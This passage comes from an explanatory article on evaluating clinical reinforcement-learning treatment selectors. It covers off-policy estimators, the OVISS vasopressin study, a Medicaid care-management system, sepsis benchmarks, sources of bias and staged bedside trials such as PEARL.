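This update passes back the average value of the next options that the policy under evaluation would choose, whereas Q-learning passes back the value of the best next option. In the earlier table of four options for low blood pressure, the selector picks the vasopressor, worth 0.76, and the doctors' mixture of choices is worth 0.73. With a discount factor of 0.98, the update passes back 0.745 to the previous step when evaluating the selector and 0.715 when evaluating the doctors. After many passes, the evaluator averages the predicted values over patients' first states.

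This method needs no clinician probabilities, and its estimates vary less. But it still needs complete records, and its predictions must be right for the options the selector would choose. Where doctors rarely chose those options, its predictions are guesses, and it has no diagnostic like the effective sample size to reveal the problem. The evaluator should also fit a separate model instead of reusing the selector's own values, because the selector favors options whose values are overestimated.

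*Doubly robust estimation* starts from the predictions and uses the weights to correct them. For a single decision, with *Q̂* as the predicted value, the formula is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\, \hat Q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big) \Big]$$

Suppose a model predicts survival chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the five patients under the selector's choices, an average of 0.64. Patients 1 and 3 survived, with predictions of 0.8, which adds 2 × 0.2 and 1.25 × 0.2. Patient 2 died, with a prediction of 0.5, which subtracts 4 × 0.5. The corrections total −1.35, or −0.27 per patient, so the estimate falls to 0.37.

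| Method | Estimate for the selector | What must be right, besides complete records and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 0.65 | The clinicians' probabilities |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.45 | The clinicians' probabilities, with enough patients for the bias to fade |
| Predictions alone | 0.64 | The predictions for the selector's choices |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | Either the probabilities or the predictions |

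The clinicians' average was 0.60, so the selector does better than the clinicians under two methods and worse under two. With enough patients, a doubly robust estimate is still right if one of its two models is wrong. Double robustness doesn't protect against a factor missing from the records, because that makes both models wrong.

Such disagreements also occur in real data. Pei and colleagues evaluated a policy that followed the AI Clinician's general approach. The doubly robust estimate of its value was −0.52, far below the clinicians' 0.67, while fitted Q evaluation gave 0.65, above the clinicians' 0.57. For a policy that picked among all 25 actions at random, the doubly robust estimate was −1.50, which is impossible because it is worse than if every patient had died. An impossible value is a sign of error, but a wrong estimate can also fall within the possible range.

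Zhao recommends reporting results from several estimators with their uncertainty, along with the effective sample size and simple clinical baselines, and treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic. Agreement between the doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, because both use the same predictions and an error in those predictions can shift both estimates in the same direction.

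### When to start vasopressin in septic shock

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is among the largest evaluations of this kind. Septic shock is sepsis with blood pressure so low that the patient needs a vasopressor. Doctors start with norepinephrine, and guidelines suggest considering adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low. No trial has settled when to add it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a system to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin or wait. Doctors use both options. The system did not choose doses or decide when to stop the drug.

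They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and held back another 628. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals, in three separate datasets. About 41% of these patients died in hospital.

| In the three outside datasets | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
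| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule and the doctors differ most in how many patients they give vasopressin. Their median start times describe different groups of patients, so the rule's earlier median doesn't mean it started the same patients an hour earlier. In the Boston dataset, the rule's median start was an hour later than the doctors'. Among patients whom both started on vasopressin, the rule and the doctors chose the same hour for only 14%.

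#### The gain in reward

The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The rule had an advantage in all three outside datasets. In the 628 held-back California patients, the advantage was 15 points (interval −48 to 129), which is compatible with no gain. The rule treats 87% of patients, compared with 31% for clinicians, so it will often depart from what doctors did, but the main article reports no effective sample size.

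The points don't measure how many lives are saved. According to *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website for intensive care doctors, the scoring subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each hour of survival. It also added 1 point each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose, and 3 for a fall in the organ failure score. A patient who left intensive care after 24 hours could therefore get the same 24 points for survival as one who died there after 44 hours.

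The comparison with clinicians is also less direct than it sounds. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe the comparator as the clinicians' observed actions, but The Bottom Line describes it as a model trained to copy them and notes that the article doesn't report the model's accuracy. That accuracy can matter a great deal, as the two models trained to copy the sepsis doctors showed.

#### The link with mortality

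In a second analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues recorded for each hour whether the doctor had done what the rule recommended. They then compared the odds of death between care that matched the recommendation and care that did not, reweighting patients to account for recorded differences in their condition. The odds of death were 19% lower with matching care (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). In a group where 41% die, that would correspond to a death rate of about 36%. Matching care was also associated with lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but with no difference in mechanical ventilation.

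This analysis compares patients whose care happened to match the rule with those whose care did not. It doesn't estimate how many patients would die if a hospital adopted the rule. Because the rule recommended vasopressin much more often than doctors gave it, most disagreements probably involved patients who did not receive it. Among patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, the analysis found no clear effect, so the evidence covers the rule's advice to start the drug but not its advice to withhold it.

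The result also depended on design choices. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with different reward weights. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of matching care and the risk of death by 46%. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had brought it under control.

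Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, find the benefit in OVISS larger than expected from randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test this rule, so better timing could explain part of the difference, but bias could too.

#### The missing simple rule

Three fixed rules for starting vasopressin did significantly worse than the doctors. One started the drug when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, another when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and the third when blood pressure was still low 12 hours after shock began. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug later than guidelines and recent evidence suggest, and they propose thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min or 6 hours. Those are close to the typical values at which the learned rule started the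 drug, so comparing it with them would be a much harder test. If starting at 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine did as well as the learned rule, a hospital could use that threshold and would not need a selector.

One of the study's checks gives the learned rule some support. To test for bias, Kalimouttou and colleagues analysed a rule that started vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Its odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), so it did not show the same benefit as the learned rule. The learned rule may be using helpful information about individual patients, but comparing it with the thresholds that Murray and colleagues propose would test this better.

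In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, intensive care physician Natalie Achamallah says OVISS doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Her reading is fair, but the study does give a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, which should test a simple threshold as well as the learned rule.

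### Choosing the next step in Medicaid care management

A study of care management comes closer to a selector that chooses from an expert-written list. Care management teams in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, include community health workers and help patients with medical and social problems. They often have to decide which problem to address first. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), who all work at the company Waymark, used records of 3,175 patients in Virginia and Washington to train a system that recommends the next step.

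Clinical experts and existing protocols supplied nine options: support for substance use, mental health or chronic conditions; help with food, housing, transport, utilities or childcare; and watchful waiting. After a filter removed options inappropriate for the patient, the system picked one at a time. The training method, SARSA, resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the value of what staff actually did next, not the value of the best next option. Its values therefore estimate only what happens if staff follow one recommendation and then carry on as usual.

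Basu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how patients' circumstances would change after each option. They used it to simulate the 318 patients in the test set twice, once under staff practice and once under the system. In the simulations, 58% of patients had an emergency visit or hospital admission under staff practice and 46% did under the system, a difference of 12 percentage points (2.2 to 21.8). At that rate, the system would prevent one such event for about every eight patients. A doubly robust check estimated the difference at 11.2 points (1.8 to 20.6).

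Both estimates use the same records, so factors missing from those records could bias both in the same direction. If staff offered mental health support mainly to patients who were visibly struggling, and the records did not capture this, both methods would make that support look less useful than it is. The agreement between the estimates is therefore not a sign that unrecorded factors are unlikely to have biased the result much, although Basu and colleagues interpret it that way. Elsewhere in the article, they acknowledge that their analysis may not account for such factors and that a randomised trial would give stronger evidence.

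The recommendations themselves are a larger problem:

| Next step | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition support | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing help | 10% | 3% |
| Food help | 9% | 1% |

The system recommended substance use support about a quarter of the time, although staff almost never chose it. If staff chose it equally rarely across the whole dataset, and each patient had ten recorded decisions, there would be only about 30 examples to learn its effects from. The predicted benefit of these recommendations is therefore mostly extrapolation. The network's average calibration error was also 8 percentage points, which is large compared with the predicted gain of 12.

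Two reviewers read 200 cases in which staff and the system disagreed. They concluded that the system was better than staff at recognising how social and medical needs interact, such as when poor housing worsens a lung condition or someone with diabetes lacks food. But the system recommended housing and food help far less often than staff did, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The reviewers also chose these cases to illustrate disagreements, so their review can suggest reasons for the system's choices but can't show that those choices were better.

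Staff practice was a sensible comparator because the study sorted staff decisions into the same nine options. But the study did not compare the system with picking at random from the options left after filtering, always giving the most common next step for similar patients, or following a fixed rule such as "start with the patient's greatest recorded risk". The system's reward already included a bonus for matching that risk, so comparing the system with this rule would show how much the learning had added.

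## Errors that make the selector look better than it is

Much of the Medicaid system's predicted benefit came from an option that staff almost never chose. Unreliable estimates of the benefit of rarely chosen options are one of several errors that can make a selector seem to beat clinicians when it doesn't. Most of these errors can't be detected from the final score, so a reviewer has to check for them separately.

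### Invented results for rare treatments

ICU-Sepsis is a public benchmark that simulates an intensive care unit. Researchers built it from real sepsis records so that anyone could score a policy exactly. It has 713 patient states and 25 possible actions, which makes 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these appear more than 20 times in the records, so the researchers had to invent what happens after the other 87%.

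*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares two ways of filling these gaps. Under the *mean rule*, the benchmark's default, a rare action works as well as the average of the well-recorded actions in the same state. Under the *terminate rule*, the patient dies after a rare action. The scores below are survival rates in the simulated unit.

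| Policy | Stays with at least one rare action | Terminate rule | Mean rule | If every patient given a rare action survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded actions | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, well-recorded actions only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, all actions allowed | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
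| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random pick from all 25 actions | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the mean rule, choosing treatments at random scores about as well as the doctors do, because the rule assigns every rare treatment the effect of average care, however dangerous the treatment may be. The terminate rule penalizes the doctors heavily too, because nearly half of the simulated stays include at least one choice that is unusual for the patient's state.

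Under the third policy, 70.5% of patients survive without ever receiving a rare action, and 13.3% receive at least one. Whatever is assumed about rare actions, survival must therefore lie between 70.5%, if everyone who receives one dies, and 83.8%, if they all live. The mean rule's 80.2% is an upper bound only if rare treatments are no better than the common ones whose average replaces them. A policy that uses only well-recorded actions has a single score because none of its patients reach the invented part of the benchmark.

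One policy reliably beats another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues applied this test to policies from 20 learning methods. Among the comparisons in which at least one policy used rare actions, only 6.6% passed without a further assumption. Assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit raised the share to 46.3%, but half of the comparisons that needed this assumption failed if rare treatments had 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit. For the third policy in the table, a tenth of the largest possible benefit is only 0.4 percentage points of survival. Without the assumption, no policy reliably beats the clinicians, because the best one scores 0.875 and the clinicians could score as high as 0.892.

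The mean rule also prevents the benchmark from showing whether a restricted list helps. If a policy uses rare actions, replacing each one with a random pick from the common actions produces a restricted policy with the same score. A designer who found no difference between the two policies might wrongly conclude that the restriction was pointless.

A reviewer can ask what share of patients would receive at least one rarely recorded option, and what the score would be if all of those patients died. Rare treatments are not necessarily dangerous, but if the gain disappears under this test, it depends on a guess about their outcomes. A ranking that passes holds up however the benchmark fills in those outcomes, but the benchmark may still be wrong about patients. On a sepsis simulator whose true results were known, all 152,237 comparisons that passed were right when the benchmark had exact results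 for common actions. When it had to estimate those results from simulated records, 10.6% of the comparisons that passed were wrong.

### Measurements from after the decision

Most sepsis studies divide each patient's record into four-hour windows. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls to 55 mmHg at 13:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 13:30, and the pressure is back to 70 by 15:00. If researchers take both the state and the action from the 12:00 to 16:00 window, the state includes readings from after the drug worked.

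This makes the drug look better than it is. Suppose half of patients respond to it, and 85% of responders survive, compared with 60% of the others. Overall, 72.5% of patients given the drug survive. But in the misaligned records, patients who received it and have a pressure near 70 are mostly responders, so its estimated value in that state is close to 0.85. At the bedside, the selector has to choose before anyone knows whether the patient will respond.

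*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) avoids this by pairing everything known by the end of one window with the treatment given in the next. But this alignment can leave out information the doctor had. The doctor who acted at 13:30 knew about the fall at 13:00, but the state stops at 12:00, so the doctor seems to have treated a patient with normal pressure. Shorter windows leave out less of what the doctor knew.

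Selecting patients by a later diagnosis also uses information that was unavailable when treatment decisions were made. Sun and Tang's records begin up to 28 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis, when clinicians could not be sure that the patient would develop it. Testing a selector only on such patients doesn't show how it performs on similar patients who turned out to have something else.

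#### How long each step should be

Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour steps. Sun and Tang trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same set of 18,377 intensive care stays, and evaluated each on records divided in all four ways. The reward was 100 for survival, and the doctors' care scored 94.1. On one-hour records, the policies that took their limits from a simple model of doctors' choices scored as follows:

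| Step used in training | Score | 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1 to 98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0 to 99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6 to 96.4 | 50 |

The highest score is based on the least data, and the intervals overlap too much to identify a best time step. Sun and Tang favour steps of one or two hours because those policies were the most stable across their tests. The pattern changed when they used a neural network to model the doctors' choices. On four-hour records, fitted Q evaluation gave all four policies based on the simple model the same score, 95.3.

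Longer steps also make the evidence look stronger. Policies trained with one-hour steps had an effective sample size of 48 on one-hour records and 341 on eight-hour records of the same patients. The eight-hour records contain fewer decisions per patient, so there are fewer weights to multiply. Clinicians would still have to make the decisions that the longer steps leave out.

Fixed time steps cause problems even when the alignment is right. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, in a simulated navigation task and with simulated diabetes patients, programs trained on records resampled to regular intervals did significantly worse when making live decisions. The resampling had created sequences of events that never happened and distorted how long treatments seemed to take to work. Off-policy evaluation could miss the problem when the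 test records had been resampled in the same way as the training records, according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, which reports on the same work.

The best check is to replay some original records event by event, giving the selector only the data that had arrived by each decision. A quicker check is to pick 20 recorded decisions at random and compare the time of every measurement in the state with the time of the treatment. The time to use for a laboratory result is when the doctor could first read it, which may be an hour after the nurse drew the blood.

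### Sicker patients and stronger treatment

Doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill the patient is, so a treatment's recorded results also reflect how ill its recipients were. Stopping a vasopressor is an extreme case, because doctors stop the drug both when a patient recovers and when a patient is dying and the aim has changed to comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records have no label to distinguish these decisions. In the research it cites, the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%.

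In the records, the vasopressor was stopped just before death, so a selector that continued it would appear to save patients whom nothing could have saved. A program that imitates doctors could make the opposite mistake and learn to stop the drug as patients get worse. A list of options inferred from the records would then include "no vasopressor" for the patients who need one. This could help explain why two policies in the low blood pressure study recommended no treatment for the sickest patients. Reviewers should ask whether the researchers identified patients who were moved to comfort care and ended their records at that decision.

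#### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found a similar problem in the reward. Rhee trained selectors on data from 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals to choose among six options for preventing clots, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin. The reward depended mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee used fitted Q evaluation to estimate the selectors' gain over doctors.

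| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability at three months, compared with prediction | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| The same, with early worsening also compared with prediction | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
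| Disability at one year, compared with prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

A separate model predicted each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival, and the adjusted reward was the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 1. The first patient's result looks worse on the raw scale, but the adjusted reward is positive for the first patient and zero for the second.

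The prediction depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, so subtracting it shifts the selector's score and the doctors' score by the same amount. If the evaluation had fully separated severity from treatment, the subtraction would not have changed the gain. The gain vanished, so the evaluation had counted differences between patients as part of the selector's gain. The one-year comparison is the clearest evidence of this, because the three-month adjustment also removed a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery.

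One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the largest apparent gain was less than a tenth of a point. A gain can be statistically significant in a large registry and still be too small to matter to a patient. These hospitals also had little room for improvement, since more than 80% of their patients with atrial fibrillation already received an anticoagulant.

A common check for confounding failed to catch the problem. The *E-value* is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result. Severity was recorded, and the E-value doesn't measure bias from a recorded factor that the analysis handles badly. The vasopressin study's figure of 46% corresponds to an E-value of 1.46. Rhee's gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems almost impossible for an unrecorded factor to explain, but Rhee's version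 divides the gain by its standard error, so it rises with the size of the study even if the gain stays the same.

Across about 450 training runs, reusing the selector's own values inflated the estimates to 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q evaluation, which fits a separate model. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes fitted Q evaluation, an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients, an adjusted reward and a second analysis that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The checklist is sensible, but it is based on a single registry and nobody has tested it on another yet.

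### Better outcomes when doctors happened to agree

VentPilot is an offline reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that VentPilot's developers trained it on records from 3,002 adults and tested it on records from 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days (days alive and breathing without the machine) in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting for recorded differences between patients.

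A difference of that size can appear even if the recommendations have no effect. Suppose 100 stable patients average 20 ventilator-free days and 100 unstable patients average 8, whatever settings they receive. Doctors follow standard settings for stable patients and improvise for unstable ones, so their care matches the system's advice for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Patients whose care matched the advice average 16.4 days and the rest average 11.6, a gap of 4.8 days.

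Weighting removes this gap only if the records capture what made the patients unstable. Nonalgorithmic notes that a doctor may have chosen a setting because of a change that the data captured poorly. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but it used the same records and measured reward, not days off the ventilator.

This argument is common. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* used it for a system that controls breathing support as patients wake from general anaesthesia, and reported worse outcomes when doctors' settings differed more from the system's. The *H. pylori* and vasopressin comparisons described earlier have the same form.

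A reviewer can ask for the same comparison using a rule with no medical insight, such as "keep the current setting". If patients whose care matched that rule also did better, the comparison mostly measures how easy they were to treat. The vasopressin study's two-hour rule was a check of this kind, but it can't rule out bias that affects only the learned rule.

### Trying many versions and reporting the best

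Researchers choose a reward, a step length, a learning method and a way of evaluating the result. If they try many combinations and report the best one, some of its apparent gain will be luck. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. The results changed significantly with the evaluation measure and the problem setup, and in some cases a random policy beat the learned ones.

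Rhee tried 14 rewards. Even if a selector were no better than doctors, 14 independent tests would have a 30% chance of producing at least one statistically significant gain. The first gain in the stroke table, with a p-value of 0.048, would not remain significant after correction for 14 tests. The second, with a p-value of 0.0002, would remain significant but was still misleading, because the correction accounts only for chance.

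Choosing the policy with the highest estimated score makes this worse. Among Sun and Tang's candidates, scores were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew, so the highest scores were the least reliable. Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before picking the highest score, but they chose the minimum by hand and used a different one for each step length. Researchers should write down the whole procedure before they open the test data, and reviewers should ask how many versions the researchers tried and how the rejected ones scored.

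### Moving to another hospital

A gain at one hospital may not carry over to another. VentPilot's association was smaller at the Mayo Clinic than in Seoul, and the language-model system for sepsis had a much smaller estimated gain in Beijing than in its original data. Chance could explain part of both drops. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that estimates from records may not hold in other settings or after clinical practice changes.

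Moving a selector from intensive care to an emergency department would be a severe test, because intensive care patients have frequent measurements and a history of recent treatment, while a patient who arrived 20 minutes ago may have neither. If the program replaces a missing lactate with a typical value, it will treat a very sick patient as an average one. Missing data can also distort the reward. In Rhee's registry, about 80% of patients had no severity score at 24 hours, and the reward for early improvement counted each of them as zero. The training data may also exclude the kinds of patients the new department sees. Sun and Tang, for example, kept only stays long enough to contain an eight-hour step.

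Before using a selector developed at another hospital, a hospital should run it on its own recent patients without showing clinicians the recommendations. It should measure how often each input is missing and how often each recommended option appears in its records for similar patients, and calculate the effective sample size. It should also recount the cases behind each option, since an option with 500 cases at the original hospital may have five at the new one.

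### What a restricted list does about these errors

| Error | Effect of limiting the selector to well-recorded options |
|---|---|
| Invented results for rare treatments | Large reduction |
| Measurements from after the decision | None |
| Confounding by severity | Little, because doctors also choose between common options according to how ill the patient is |
| Better outcomes when doctors happened to agree | None |
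| Reporting the best of many versions | Some reduction, because policies have less room to differ |
| Moving to another hospital | Some reduction, if the new hospital repeats the counts |

The first row applies only to well-recorded options, because the value of a rare treatment is a guess even if an expert proposed it. Bedside experts can help with confounding in one way that counting how often each option was recorded can't. They can leave out "no vasopressor" for a patient who needs the drug, even if that option appears often in the records of dying patients.

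Alif and colleagues found in simulations that errors remain even when policies are restricted. When the benchmark had to estimate the results of common actions, 14.4% of the supposedly reliable comparisons between two restricted policies were wrong, compared with 2.7% of the other comparisons. In one setting, with 2,000 simulated patients and a minimum of five cases per option, five restricted methods scored between 0.444 and 0.453 on the benchmark, above a sixth method's 0.440. Their true scores were between 0.364 and 0.422, below the sixth method's 0.431, and all 89 of their apparently reliable wins were false.

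Removing a relevant fact, diabetes, from the simulated patients' records did more damage. The share of supposedly reliable comparisons that were wrong rose from 7.5% to 43.7%, even though rare actions could add at most 0.001 to the best possible score. The researchers also tried intervals wide enough to account properly for estimation error, but with 2,000 to 10,000 simulated patients, these covered at least 94% of the range of possible scores and could not distinguish between any two policies.

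## Testing the system on new patients against usual care

Even careful analysis of old records can't show whether a selector helps patients, because none of those patients were treated on its advice. A hospital has to test it on new patients. Zhao recommends first running the selector silently, then using it as advice in a limited way, then running a controlled trial if the risks allow one. Each step exposes more patients to the selector's mistakes, so moving to the next step requires evidence from the one before.

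### What each stage has to show

| Stage | Who sees the recommendation | What the hospital should know before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody who is treating the patient | Data arrive in time, every recommendation is on the patient's list, and independent doctors find hardly any dangerous ones |
| Bedside use with clinicians deciding | The treating clinicians, for a small number of patients | Clinicians catch dangerous recommendations, follow enough of the others for a trial to detect a benefit, and lose no time in emergencies |
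| Randomised trial | Clinicians in one arm | Patients do better than under usual care, and no important group does worse |
| Monitored use | All clinicians | The benefit lasts |

In silent running, the selector receives live data and stores its recommendations while clinicians treat patients as usual. This exposes problems that don't appear in tidy research records, such as late laboratory results. It also measures how often the selector and the clinicians disagree, which largely determines how big the later trial must be.

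Finding no dangerous recommendations in a silent run is only moderately reassuring. If doctors review 300 recommendations and find none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a unit that makes ten decisions for each of 1,000 patients a year, that would be 100 dangerous recommendations a year. Reviewers also have to avoid treating a recommendation as dangerous just because they disagree with it. Festor and colleagues point out that a system meant to improve on standard care will recommend things clinicians would not have done, so clinicians have to tell better ideas from harmful ones.

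Silent running can't measure benefit, because every patient still gets the clinicians' treatment. It can also miss some failures. Zhao notes that a new policy changes which states patients reach later. A selector that gives sound advice about a patient whom clinicians have treated for six hours may give poor advice after six hours of treatment based on its own recommendations.

### The AI Clinician's XP1 and XP2 studies

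The developers of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system from 2018, planned to follow these steps in British hospitals. Their first study, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The system would first run silently in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Researchers would later show its recommendations to clinicians to find out whether they accepted the tool.

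MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes how senior intensive care doctors assess the system in the background. They state the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give, see the system's doses, and then state their own again. They also rate the system's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers record how much of the necessary data is available around the clock, how long the system takes to respond and how often it freezes. These measurements are right for a silent run, but a dose that doctors rate as appropriate may be no better than the one the patient received.

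XP2 would run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, which is too few to detect a change in mortality. The aim was to test whether the system could work on a busy unit before a large randomised trial measured its effect on patients.

Searches in late 2026 found no published results from either study. Another copy of the XP2 entry, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the planned dates as 28 February to 30 June 2023 and the status as unknown. Nobody has updated the entry since the planned start date, and it doesn't show whether XP2 enrolled anyone. The delay may be unrelated to how well the system works, but the best-known selector for sepsis still has no public evidence from the bedside.

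### Trials that compared choosing with picking at random

Randomised trials have tested selectors on decisions with lower stakes. The most informative is PEARL, a trial of messages that encourage people to walk more (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). It enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers who reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, one group received no messages, while participants in the other three groups received one a day from the same library of about 155. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages and checked the rest, which language models had drafted.

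The three message groups differed only in how the system chose each message's theme and time of day from 12 options (six themes and two times). For one group, it chose at random. For another, it followed a fixed rule based on a survey about what stopped people from exercising. For the third, a bandit picked the option with the best predicted effect on steps over the next 24 hours, and the researchers retrained it every week on results from the whole group.

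| Comparison | Extra steps a day in month 1 | Extra steps a day in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector against no messages | 296 | 210 |
| Selector against random picks | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Selector against the fixed rule | 238 | 135 (not significant) |
| Random picks against no messages | 78 (not significant) | 63 (not significant) |

The random group's messages came from the same library, so the selector's lead over no messages can be split into the effect of sending messages and the effect of choosing them. In the first month, sending random messages added an estimated 78 steps, and using the selector to choose them added another 218. The experts' fixed rule did no better than random picks in either month.

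The trial also needed the group that received no messages. In the first month, the selector's group walked 676 more steps a day than before the trial, but the group without messages also walked 390 more. A before-and-after comparison of the selector's group alone would have made the selector look more than twice as effective as it was.

#### How firm the PEARL result is

By the second month, the selector's lead over random picks was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval was about −15 to 309 steps, so the advantage may have lasted or disappeared. Lee and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 200 steps.

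Lee and colleagues named four comparisons in the second month as the trial's main test: random picks against no messages, the fixed rule against random picks, the selector against random picks, and the selector against the fixed rule. None was significant. The selector did significantly better than no messages, and the abstract presents this among the main results, but it was not one of the four comparisons. The trial was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov retrospectively, so readers can't use the registry to confirm that the comparisons were chosen before the researchers saw the data. Late registration usually raises the worry that researchers picked whichever outcome came out well, but the stated main outcomes here did not come out well.

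The paper contradicts itself about how much the selector explored. The selector used epsilon-greedy choice, and the paper defines ε in the usual way, as the share of picks made at random. The reported ε of 0.7 or 0.8 would therefore make most of the selector's messages random. But the paper also says that a *lower* ε means more exploration, which would make only 20 to 30% of them random. If most messages were random, the 218-step advantage came from the minority that the selector chose, and a selector that explored less might do much better. Nobody can reproduce the system without knowing which definition it used.

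The analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper reports 68%). It excluded people who did not wear the tracker enough, among others. It kept 55% of the group without messages and 59% of the selector's group. These exclusions may have made the groups less comparable than they were at the start.

Lee and colleagues also raise a problem with any trial of a selector that keeps learning. One person's results influence the messages others receive, so the people in the selector's group are not independent, and standard statistical methods can make the results look more certain than they are. A trial of a drug selector would be easier to interpret if the selector did not change during the trial.

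#### A smaller trial with the same comparison

DIAMANTE also compared a selector with random picks from the same bank of messages. Aguilera (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, rather than the planned 276. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by an estimated 19% when a bandit chose the messages by Thompson sampling, compared with 1.6% when messages were random and 3.9% in a group that received only a weekly mood question.

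The groups finished with similar step counts despite their different percentage gains. The selector's group started lowest, at an estimated 3,197 steps, and finished at about 3,800, while the random group went from 3,698 to about 3,760. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore be the selector's group catching up from a low start. The statistical model also allowed people to have different starting levels but not different trends, which tends to make a difference between trends look too certain. The selector's advantage was significant among the 63 people recruited from clinics but not among the 105 recruited online.

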